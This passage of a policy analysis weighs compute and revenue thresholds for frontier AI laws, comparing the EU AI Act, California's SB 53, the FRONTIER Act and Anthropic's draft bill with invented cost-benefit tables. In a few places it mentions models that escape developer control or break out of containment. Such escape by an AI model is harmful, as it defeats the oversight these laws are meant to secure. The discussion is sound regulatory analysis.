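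To turn that percentage into a cut-off, a regulator must know how p rises with the measured quantity. Assume that p is 0.5 per cent for a model trained with 10^25 operations and grows in proportion to compute. The table compares the testing duty with a cheap notification and with a licence that a developer must obtain before release. All the numbers are invented.

| Duty | Cost per model | Share of a $1 billion loss prevented | Pays when p is above | Cut-off |
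|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator | $20,000 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 × 10^24 |
| Test and report | $2 million | 10% | 2% | 4 × 10^25 |
| Obtain a licence | $120 million | 60% | 20% | 4 × 10^26 |

The right cut-off for the licence is 200 times the one for the notification, even though the models and the danger are the same in both rows. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether 10^25 is too low without knowing what happens to a developer above it. The right cut-off also depends on the loss, L. If L were $10 billion, all three cut-offs would fall to a tenth of these values, so people who agree entirely about the technology could still want different cut-offs.

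A law can impose several duties at once, with the heavier ones starting at higher cut-offs. The licence should then be judged only on what it adds to the lighter duties. Suppose a model near the upper cut-off would have to be tested anyway, and the licence includes those tests. The licence then costs an extra $118 million and prevents an extra 50 per cent of the loss, so it is worth its cost only when p is above 23.6 per cent. This raises its cut-off to about 4.7 × 10^26.

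### Two cut-offs for 200 models

We can also use the rule to compare two proposed cut-offs. Suppose ten of 200 models are dangerous, meaning that each would cause a $1 billion loss if left unregulated. A cut-off of 10^25 covers 60 of the 200 models, and one of 10^26 covers 15.

| | Cut-off at 10^25 | Cut-off at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and caught | 9 | 5 |
| Dangerous and missed | 1 | 5 |
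| Harmless but needlessly bound | 51 | 10 |
| Harmless and left alone | 139 | 180 |

The lower cut-off covers 45 more models than the higher one, including four dangerous ones. If the duty is to test and report, covering them costs 45 × $2 million, or $90 million, and prevents 4 × $100 million, or $400 million, in harm. The lower cut-off is then clearly better, even though it binds five times as many harmless models.

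For the licence, lowering the cut-off would cost $5.4 billion and prevent only $2.4 billion of losses. The licence should therefore start at the higher cut-off, where 15 licences cost $1.8 billion and prevent $3 billion of losses.

The right place for a cut-off depends on how dangerous the models just above it are, so the average across all the models above it can mislead. Nine of the 60 models above the lower cut-off are dangerous, or 15 per cent, but the share is only about 9 per cent among the 45 models that the lower cut-off adds. Suppose some other duty is worth imposing only when p is above 12 per cent. The average would seem to justify imposing it at the lower cut-off, but its burden would outweigh its benefit for every model between the two cut-offs. The average exceeds 12 per cent only because it includes the models above 10^26, which are more often dangerous.

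### Why nobody can fill in the table

No regulator knows the real numbers. Developers keep most compute totals private, so even the number of models above each cut-off is uncertain. The number of dangerous models is much harder to estimate. Baker Botts notes that the incidents AI companies have disclosed include no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths, so regulators have no past catastrophes to calculate a rate from.

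Their absence proves less than it may seem to. According to the Epoch AI estimates that CSIS cites, about 18 models were above 10^25 operations in May 2026. If each had a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none would be

0.85^18 ≈ 0.05.

So a clean record from 18 models is weak evidence against a risk of 15 per cent per model, and it is almost no help in telling a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, the difference that decides between the duties above. With only three models above 10^26, even a 60 per cent risk for each would leave a 6 per cent chance of no catastrophe. The evidence is actually a little weaker than these figures suggest, because the newest models have been in use for only a few months and are more capable than the models on which the record is mostly based.

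The row for missed models is hard to fill in because laws with a cut-off don't require anyone to test the models below it. A regulator could pay to test a sample of them. But if it tested 20 chosen at random and found none dangerous, the true share of dangerous models could still be as high as 14 per cent. It would learn more by testing the most capable models below the cut-off, although the result would then apply only to those models.

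Nobody has good figures for s either. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and no one has compared similar developers with and without its duties. Any disasters the duties prevent are also hard to count.

Lawmakers can use the rule without a precise estimate of p if the whole plausible range falls on one side of the break-even point. Someone who believes that p is between 0.3 and 3 per cent for a model at 10^25 should support the notification and reject the licence. Testing breaks even at 2 per cent, which falls inside that range, so it would be worth gathering better evidence before deciding whether to require it.

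### How many models each cut-off will catch

It is easier to estimate how many models a cut-off will cover than how many of them are dangerous. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above 10^25 and 10^26 operations up to the end of 2028. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from Epoch AI's database of notable models, all released between 2017 and 2023. They left out 2024 because the database runs some months behind.

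Their first step was to project the total computation that the world will use for AI. The database showed compute for training growing 6.3-fold a year. Another analysis, based on chip production and on how much of the world's capacity AI will take up, gave 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning found the second more detailed and gave it three times the weight:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1.

They admit that this weighting is subjective. They then assume that 40 per cent of the total will go to training models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments, running models and other uses.

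Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90 per cent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, which used about 5 × 10^25 operations. That share came to 1.22 × 10^26 operations, enough for about six models of 2 × 10^25 each. They assumed that compute would remain about as concentrated in the largest models, and allowed each year's biggest model to use from 5 to 50 per cent of that year's training compute. This percentage greatly affects the count, because at most two developers can train at that scale if one model uses half the compute, but 20 can if it uses a twentieth. Finally, they drew models at random until they had used up each year's compute.

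| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available models in April 2025, cited by Kumar and Manning | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI's estimates for May 2026, cited by CSIS | About 18 | 3 |
| Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| 90% interval for the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

The counts in the first two rows can't both be complete, because the total number of models ever trained above 10^25 can't fall. Both counts trace back to Epoch, so they presumably use different criteria, such as whether to include models whose compute Epoch could only guess. The figure of 18 is probably too low an estimate of how many companies or models a federal law would cover.

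If the number of models above 10^26 operations had grown at a constant percentage rate from two in April 2025 to the forecast 81 at the end of 2028, it would have reached about six by May 2026. Epoch had found three. This suggests that the forecast is too high, but only weakly, because outsiders miss models whose developers disclose nothing. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations also suggests that it is too high. But in a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 are above that level, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5 are below it. If so, Anthropic alone now has about as many models above 10^26 as Epoch counted for the whole industry in May.

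The forecast counts also differ from the number of models a law would bind. Kumar and Manning point out that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model available only in China, that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose models in the EU, and that some developers may avoid releasing models that the rules would cover. The forecast could also be too low, because it leaves out models too obscure for Epoch's database and companies that take on duties by modifying someone else's model. Many duties also fall on developers rather than on individual models, and a single developer may account for ten of the models.

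In April 2025 the lower cut-off covered about 15 times as many models as the higher one, but in the median forecast for 2028 it covers only twice as many. If the invented $2 million testing duty applied to every covered model in that forecast, it would cost $330 million at 10^25 and $162 million at 10^26. The lower cut-off would be worth the extra $168 million if it caught two dangerous models among the 84 it added. But if efficiency keeps large developers below 10^26 for longer than Kumar and Manning expected, the ratio will stay high, and more of the models between the two cut-offs will be among the most capable. A cut-off defined relative to the largest training run would cover a steadier number of models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year.

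### The start-up objection to 10^25

This choice became a public dispute in October 2026. On the 16th, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill among members of Congress (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). David Sacks replied on X with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for federal legislation, Sacks said that leading models take roughly 10²⁷ operations and that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would hurt smaller ones.

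The word "eventually" is fair if we consider only compute. Under Heim and Koessler's assumptions, a final training run of 10^25 operations will cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028, which many start-ups could afford.

But Anthropic's framework, on which the company says it based the bill, adds a financial condition to the compute threshold. A developer must also exceed $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would have no duties under the framework, even if it trained ten models above 10^25. Baker Botts does not say whether the draft bill also contains the financial condition, so anyone relying on it should check the bill's text. If the bill does contain it, the condition would address most of Sacks's concerns about small companies.

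The FRONTIER Act has a higher compute cut-off than Anthropic's framework, but it can cover a young company that the framework would exempt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that under the bill any developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations would owe transparency reports and incident reports, whatever its revenue. Heavier duties would start at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The top tier, which sets the same two measures at $5 billion and $10 billion, would include roughly five companies. The table applies both sets of rules to three invented developers.

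| Developer | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up: model at 3 × 10^25, $20 million in revenue, $60 million a year on research | No duties | No duties |
| One-year-old laboratory: model at 2 × 10^26, $10 million in revenue, $300 million spent on research | No duties | Transparency and incident reports |
| Established company: largest model at 5 × 10^25, $3 billion in AI revenue | All duties | No duties |

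California lawmakers have used revenue to address this objection before. They raised SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

The objection is still partly right. A covered developer may pass its costs on to start-ups that buy access to its models. A young company that raises several billion dollars could also exceed the research-spending cut-off before it has many customers, although a company spending $1 billion a year on research can presumably pay for an audit.

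Another founder, Brivael Le Pogam, made nearly the opposite complaint. His company, Argil, makes AI video, and he was responding to Amodei's essay, which proposed a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that rules applying only to laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and shut everyone else out. Raising the cut-off would satisfy Sacks but make Le Pogam's problem worse, since the regulator would have even fewer companies to consult. Changing the number would not resolve his concern, which is about who influences the regulator.

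### Anthropic's case for the lower number

When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might leave out some powerful models. The company has since concluded that this is happening, and McCandlish's disclosure is its main evidence.

IT之家 reports that, according to McCandlish, Anthropic thinks the lower cut-off is reasonable even though it may affect Anthropic more than its rivals. A proposal that costs its author something is more believable, but the cost here is small. If ten more Claude models needed a $2 million test, Anthropic would pay $20 million. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November.

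The company also has more to gain than a reputation for candour. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its bill would also replace some of the state rules it now has to follow. Fixed costs can protect a large company from small rivals, as Sacks argues, but the bill's revenue and spending test would exempt small rivals from those costs, and Anthropic's largest competitors would have the same duties as Anthropic.

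Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes Sacks as an AI investor, and investors in young AI companies gain if those companies have fewer rules to follow. A network backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the Illinois law, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes the endorsements as a sign that frontier companies don't expect compliance to be burdensome. That is probably right for companies of their size, but the endorsements are poor evidence of how burdensome compliance would be for smaller ones.

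### Critics who find the bill too weak

The angriest responses to Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill came from people who want stricter rules. Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised within days to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

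Most of this criticism is about the limits on the government's power to block a model, not the 10^25 cut-off. The government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent and would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Mother Jones objects that this excludes fraud. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

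A threshold on the size of the loss is a poor match for the rule p × L × s > c, because it ignores probability. The government could not block a model with a 90 per cent chance of enabling an $800 million cyberattack, which is an expected loss of $720 million. It could block a model with a 5 per cent chance of enabling a $2 billion attack, an expected loss of only $100 million, if the judge found the risk foreseeable and imminent.

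Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the bar came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes him but remains unconvinced. thezvi argues that the bar was always a compromise with industry, and that the attack on Hugging Face has since shown how serious an attack can be without meeting it, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. This is a strong argument about the power to block a model but a weaker one about reporting, since Cimino says the draft would require a report whenever a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems.

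They also disagree about how quickly the government should be able to act. Cimino compares the court procedure to emergency orders for chemical and workplace hazards, and wants a meaningful standard of proof because a power to halt models invites abuse. thezvi would let the government take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, reasoning that some AI accidents could be impossible to undo. A mistaken two-week shutdown is expensive, but the developer can recover from it, so it makes sense to require less proof for a short halt than for a permanent ban.

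thezvi has no product that the bill would regulate, but writes as a committed advocate of stronger rules and also had a tactical reason to reject a compromise in October, when Democrats seemed likely to win the House and perhaps the Senate. They won both, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report.

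### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of the dispute is about facts that a regulator could look up. Sacks puts leading models near 10^27 operations, and McCandlish puts most of this year's Claude models below 10^26. Both may be right, because Sacks may mean only the largest models. Training records would show how many models fall between the two figures.

Neither figure shows whether a model at 3 × 10^25 is dangerous. Sacks infers from the hundredfold gap in compute that such models are well behind the frontier, while Anthropic says some of its frontier models are not far above that level. Evaluators could find out by giving the same dangerous-capability tests to models above and below 10^26. If those between 10^25 and 10^26 scored about as high as the larger ones, little of the case for the higher cut-off would remain.

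The cost to small companies is also partly a factual matter, and the two sides often have different duties in mind. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Sacks's warning in August of "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". That is an objection to a licence, whereas Anthropic's framework requires tests, reports and outside evaluation, but no approval before each release. Fortune answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them closely. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, though a health inspection costs far less than an evaluation for biological weapons.

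Some disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. Sacks fears that the United States will fall behind China and that a few companies will control the technology, and he counts both as harms of regulation. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. Liability makes companies pay after the harm, which works less well when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. thezvi is thinking of losses that no company could repay, such as a permanent loss of human control, so for him L is enormous and almost any duty passes the test.

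If one legislator put L at $1 billion and another put it at $100 billion, their thresholds for requiring a licence would differ by a factor of 100. With the invented figures used here, both would still want developers to notify the government at 10^25.

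## Combine several measures in one rule

Many current laws and proposals combine different kinds of quantity, such as compute and revenue. This differs from setting two thresholds for the same quantity, as when a law requires a notification at one level of compute and a licence at a higher one. Two laws that combine the same thresholds can still differ greatly if one applies only to developers that meet all the conditions and the other applies to developers that meet any one of them.

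### "And", "or", filters and tiers

In the earlier hypothetical group of 200 models, ten were dangerous, and a cut-off of 10^25 operations covered nine of them and 51 harmless models. Suppose a revenue condition would cover six of the dangerous models and 38 of the harmless ones, and that the two conditions' errors are independent. Suppose also that a capability test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. The table gives the average results of four rules.

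| Rule | Dangerous models bound, of 10 | Harmless models bound, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 9 | 51 |
| Compute and revenue | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| Compute or revenue | 9.6 | 78.8 |
| Compute as a filter, then the test | 8.1 | 5.1 |

A rule that applies only to models that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds exempts most harmless models but misses almost half of the dangerous ones. A rule that applies to models that meet either threshold covers nearly every dangerous model, but also covers 79 harmless ones.

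A filter followed by a test is also an "and" rule, because the full duties apply only to a model that exceeds the filter's cut-off and then fails the test. It works better than a rule combining compute and revenue because the test, unlike revenue, measures danger. It is also affordable, since evaluators test only the 60 models above the cut-off. At $200,000 each, those tests cost $12 million, compared with $40 million for all 200 models. But a dangerous model below the cut-off is never tested, so a regulator should set the cut-off low.

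The "or" rule would be less useful if both conditions missed the same dangerous models. If the one dangerous model below the compute cut-off also came from a company with little revenue, adding revenue would cover about 28 more harmless models and no more dangerous ones. A separate cut-off for biological models would probably help more than a second measure of size.

The choice between "and" and "or" also affects when a duty starts and how easily the regulator can prove that it applies. Under an "and" rule, the duty starts only once the developer meets every condition, so a test of last year's revenue can delay it. The regulator must also prove every condition, so a single figure that only the developer knows can make the rule hard to enforce. Under an "or" rule, the regulator needs to prove only one condition.

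Joining two measures with "and" makes sense when a duty is reasonable only if both conditions hold, for instance that a model may be dangerous and that its developer can pay for an audit. "Or" suits measures that are two signs of the same thing. Anthropic's proposed test uses both. It covers developers that exceed a compute cut-off and have either high AI revenue or high research spending, each of which is evidence of a large company.

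Tiers give different developers different duties. This makes mistakes near the lowest cut-off less serious, because the developer of a harmless model there may only have to file a form. But if company size decides the tier, a dangerous model from a small company gets the lightest duties.

### How the EU classifies a model

The EU AI Act combines a number with official judgement. *Article 51* classes a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

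The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but it does not presume that a model below that figure lacks them. If a model took 4 × 10^24 operations to train but matched the leading models on suitable benchmarks, it would seem to have high-impact capabilities too, and its developer would have to notify the Commission. That duty would be hard to enforce because Article 51 doesn't specify a benchmark or score.

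Suppose a company books chips on 1 March for a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it has until 15 March to notify the Commission and supply the supporting information. With the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, such as translating documents well but doing other tasks badly. The company must prove its case. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk class. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision.

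The company may have to make its case before training starts, when its only evidence is the model's design and results from smaller models. It also has to rule out many kinds of risk. CSIS notes that the EU's list includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, so a reassuring result on a biological weapons test would not be enough.

The Commission can also designate a model itself, which is how a model below 10^25 operations would normally enter the class. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the act's scientific panel. It can designate a model if the developer should have notified the Commission but did not.

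Annex XIII of the act lists the criteria for designation. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), these include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, the cost, time and energy of training, the results of capability evaluations, and the numbers of business customers and end users. The annex does not assign weights to the criteria, so two careful officials could disagree about whether to designate the same model.

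Once six months have passed since a designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reassess the model. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. A developer that thinks the original decision was wrong would presumably have to go to court.

It is unclear whether, by December 2026, any developer had rebutted the presumption, the panel had issued an alert, or the Commission had designated a model. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 does not require it to publish developers' arguments or the panel's alerts, so outsiders may find it hard to judge how well the rebuttal and alert procedures work.

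### The California report's four kinds of threshold

The California report, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, came out in June 2025. It divides thresholds into four kinds and gives a precedent from another field for each.

| Kind | What it measures | Precedent | Advice for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff or revenue | Employers with at most ten workers are exempt from some injury records | Avoid general measures of company size |
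| Cost | Compute, money or energy used in training | Plants need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | Do not use compute alone |
| Model | Results of capability tests | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts of lead per million | Promising, if people can agree which tests to trust |
| Impact | Users or business customers | The EU's extra duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users | Promising, but developers may lack the figures, especially for open models |

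The pollution precedent is a poor match for training compute, because the pollutant itself does the harm.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the law. Legislators who want to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. Those worried about misuse of a particular capability should use test results, and those worried about disruption across society should look at impact. Legislators then need to check when each quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

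The report argues that no single measure can serve every purpose. It cautions against relying on company size because DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build an influential model. Anthropic and OpenAI also look small by number of employees, while a huge company from another industry may only be experimenting with AI. The report says that compute, if legislators use it at all, should be a simple first filter to find developers who may need closer scrutiny.

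A draft received more than 60 responses. Some respondents considered compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the draft to reject them more strongly, but everyone who discussed the thresholds acknowledged that they had significant flaws.

They also warn against letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, citing an earlier AI law in New York as evidence that this can lead to widespread non-compliance. Adding more conditions can make this worse. If a rule applies only when every condition is met, a developer can avoid it by claiming to fall below the threshold on a single number that nobody outside the company can check.

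### What California did with the advice

California enacted SB 53 three months after the report came out. The law uses compute to define which models it covers and revenue to determine which developers have the heavier duties.

This rule combines two of the report's four kinds of threshold, but it uses revenue to identify companies that can afford more paperwork and still uses compute alone to decide which models to treat as potentially dangerous. It has no later capability test that could exempt a harmless model or add a dangerous one. Legislators therefore did roughly what the report advised against, although misclassifying a model does fairly little harm because most of the duties are to publish and report.

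According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power as one of their changes to satisfy opponents.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each higher tier also carries the duties of the ones below it. The duties in the table come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

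| Tier | Conditions | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
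| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess the company's safeguards continuously |

These figures cover 36 months, so they are lower than they look. The large tier starts at an average of about $333 million a year in AI spending and $17 million in revenue. Anthropic's framework also sets a $1 billion threshold for research spending, but per year, which is three times as high. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts spending on training, security and evaluation even when a company records it as a long-term investment. It also includes affiliated companies and recalculates the totals on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company can enter the tier partway through a calendar year.

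A developer must pass both financial cut-offs to fall into either of the two upper tiers. *Congress moves at tech pace* complained that the minimum revenue in an earlier House draft would exempt a laboratory with plenty of capital and no revenue from all duties, and welcomed the new bill's solution. But the new bill only partly solves the problem, because a laboratory that spent $6 billion over three years and earned nothing would still be in the lowest tier, which doesn't require a safety framework or audit. If it never released a model, it would also have no release to report on, and would mainly have to report incidents.

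The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer uses it only internally. This power applies to frontier developers in every tier, but only to models above 10^26 operations. That threshold is hard to justify. Compute is useful when regulators don't yet know which models are dangerous, but the Secretary would need a written finding of danger to issue a final order. If officials had such a finding for a model at 4 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would still prevent them from suspending it.

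### Five models under four rules

We can compare these approaches using five hypothetical models. Each is its developer's largest. Four are on sale in both California and the EU, and the fifth is used only internally.

| Model | Training compute | Developer | What a good evaluation would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | 3 × 10^26 | $8 billion in AI revenue | No dangerous capability |
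| Rich company's efficient model | 4 × 10^25 | $3 billion in AI revenue | Can attack well-defended computer systems |
| Start-up's efficient model | 4 × 10^25 | $20 million in revenue, $60 million a year on research | The same |
| Biology model | 5 × 10^23 | $30 million in revenue | Can help design a dangerous virus |
| Internal model | 2 × 10^26 | No revenue, $2 billion a year on research | Can attack well-defended computer systems |

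The models trained with the most compute are usually among the most capable. But the largest model can be harmless, for instance if a telecoms group trains a huge model on customer calls in many languages.

This section adds a hypothetical filter rule to the real ones from the EU, California and Anthropic. It requires an independent evaluation of every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and of every model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23. The rule applies from the start of training, regardless of the developer's size. The developer takes on the full duties only if the evaluation finds a dangerous capability.

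| Model | EU | California | Anthropic's framework | Filter, then evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | Full duties, unless it rebuts the presumption | Heavier duties | All duties | Evaluation only |
| Rich company's efficient model | Full duties | None | All duties | Full duties |
| Start-up's efficient model | Full duties | None | None | Full duties |
| Biology model | Probably none | None | None | Full duties |
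| Internal model | Uncertain | Lighter duties | All duties | Full duties |

The two efficient models are identical, but only the EU and the filter rule cover both. California covers neither, because both are below 10^26 operations. Anthropic's framework covers only the rich company's model, because the start-up meets neither financial condition. This spares the start-up from writing risk reports every six months, which could take up a large part of a small team's time. But the start-up's model can break into the same computers, and a small company may well be worse at protecting it from theft. A lighter duty, such as one evaluation and basic security, would be better than a complete exemption. At $200,000, the evaluation would cost a third of one per cent of the start-up's yearly research spending.

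Anthropic says its framework covers models with capabilities strong enough to pose catastrophic risks, but the test it recommends has no capability condition. Anthropic suggests that adding one may make sense later if dangerous models come to need less compute, which is already the case in this example.

The large general model is the only harmless one of the five, but all three real rules impose their full or heavier duties on it. Only the EU lets the developer contest this, and the developer would have to show that a widely used model poses no systemic risk of any kind, including manipulation. The filter rule requires only the evaluation.

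The EU's power of designation probably doesn't cover the biology model, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and a model that only reads and writes genetic sequences probably isn't one. Annex XIII does mention biological sequences as a kind of input and output to consider, so its drafters seem to have thought about such models, perhaps as part of more general ones. The filter rule catches the biology model only because it has a separate cut-off for biological models. If its only filter were 10^25 operations, it would miss the model, as the other rules do.

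**The internal model.** The EU act is mainly about models that companies put on the market, and this company sells nothing. The EU rule might still apply, because Articles 51 and 52 count training compute and can require notification before training ends. In California, the company is a frontier developer, but its revenue is too low to trigger the heavier duties. The state's main publication duty applies when a developer releases a model, so in practice the company mostly has to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier, with much the same result. Anthropic's framework covers the company fully because of its research spending, but the framework's risk reports must cover internal models only if they are substantially riskier than the models the developer offers to outsiders. A statute should include a rule for developers that, like this one, offer no models to outsiders.

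The filter rule gets all five right because the example assumes a perfect evaluation. If the evaluation catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, as in the earlier example, its chance of catching all four dangerous ones is 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. The internal model could also escape, or a thief could copy it, before evaluators finished. A filter rule should therefore require notification and good security as soon as a model passes the filter, and make only the heavier duties depend on the evaluation's result.

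### How much to leave to officials

Designation can cover a general-purpose model that a numerical cut-off misses, and it costs less than lowering the cut-off. Suppose 100 general-purpose models were trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and two of them are dangerous. Lowering the EU's cut-off to 10^24 would impose the hypothetical $2 million testing duty on all 100, at a cost of $200 million. Designating only the two dangerous models would cost $4 million. If the developers of the other 98 each spent $50,000 on legal advice about whether their models might also be designated, the total would rise to $8.9 million.

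This comparison assumes that officials find the right two models. Developers below the cut-off have little reason to come forward, so the Commission has to rely on its scientific panel, published test results and the documents it requests. The Commission may also be slow, as it was in designating ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. Designation therefore works better for a model that remains dangerous for years than for one that could cause harm in the first week.

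Letting the Commission designate models below the compute threshold also makes the law less predictable. A company planning a training run of 8 × 10^24 operations can calculate that it will stay below the threshold, but it can't predict whether the Commission will designate the model a year later because many businesses have adopted it. A large company can ask its lawyers in Brussels what officials are thinking, but a start-up probably has no lawyers there.

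Case-by-case decisions also give companies more to lobby for. A developer may press officials not to designate its own model, or to designate a competitor's. There is little direct evidence of this for AI so far. Companies lobby over purely numerical rules too, as California's changes to SB 53 show, but a higher cut-off applies to their competitors as well.

Officials may also favour or punish particular companies. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, four months before it forced the shutdown of the company's leading models. Officials may have had good reasons for each decision, but when they decide case by case and publish little of their reasoning, outsiders can't easily tell whether they acted for safety or out of hostility to a company.

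Legislators can limit this discretion. Anthropic's framework suggests that an agency with power over models should act only on listed violations, hold equally capable models to the same standards, and face quick review by a court. The EU already has a list of criteria and a right to reassessment. It could add a deadline for answering developers' arguments and publish its reasons for each decision. It could also let a designation require only an independent evaluation at first, with heavier duties depending on the result. A developer designated by mistake would then have to undergo only one evaluation, so officials would not need much evidence to order it.

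## Expect the measure to be gamed

A rule that combines several measures still relies on figures that developers produce, and a developer near a cut-off has a reason to keep its figure low. The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Policymakers wanted to steer the economy using statistical relationships that had held in the past, and Goodhart wrote that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

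Campbell's law is more about people than Goodhart's law is. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the American psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart did. Campbell wrote that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Both happened in an experiment in Texarkana, where schools paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils answers to questions on the final test, so the scores no longer showed what the children knew, and lesson time went into memorising answers.

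*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Which one occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts. An AI trigger could fail in either way. A compute threshold might stop identifying dangerous models. A capability threshold might do harm if developers tested less to avoid a high score, because the regulator would then know less than it did without the threshold.

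### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and who selects every case in which the metric reaches a cut-off, as a legal trigger does. They describe four mechanisms that can make the metric diverge from the goal.

In the regressional mechanism, the metric contains random error, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. Suppose models' real hacking skill averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and a test adds random error with a standard deviation of 5. Real differences in skill account for 10² / (10² + 5²), or 80 per cent, of the variance in scores. If a model scores 80, the best estimate of its real skill is 50 + 0.8 × 30, or 74. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this mechanism as the easiest to deal with, since anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

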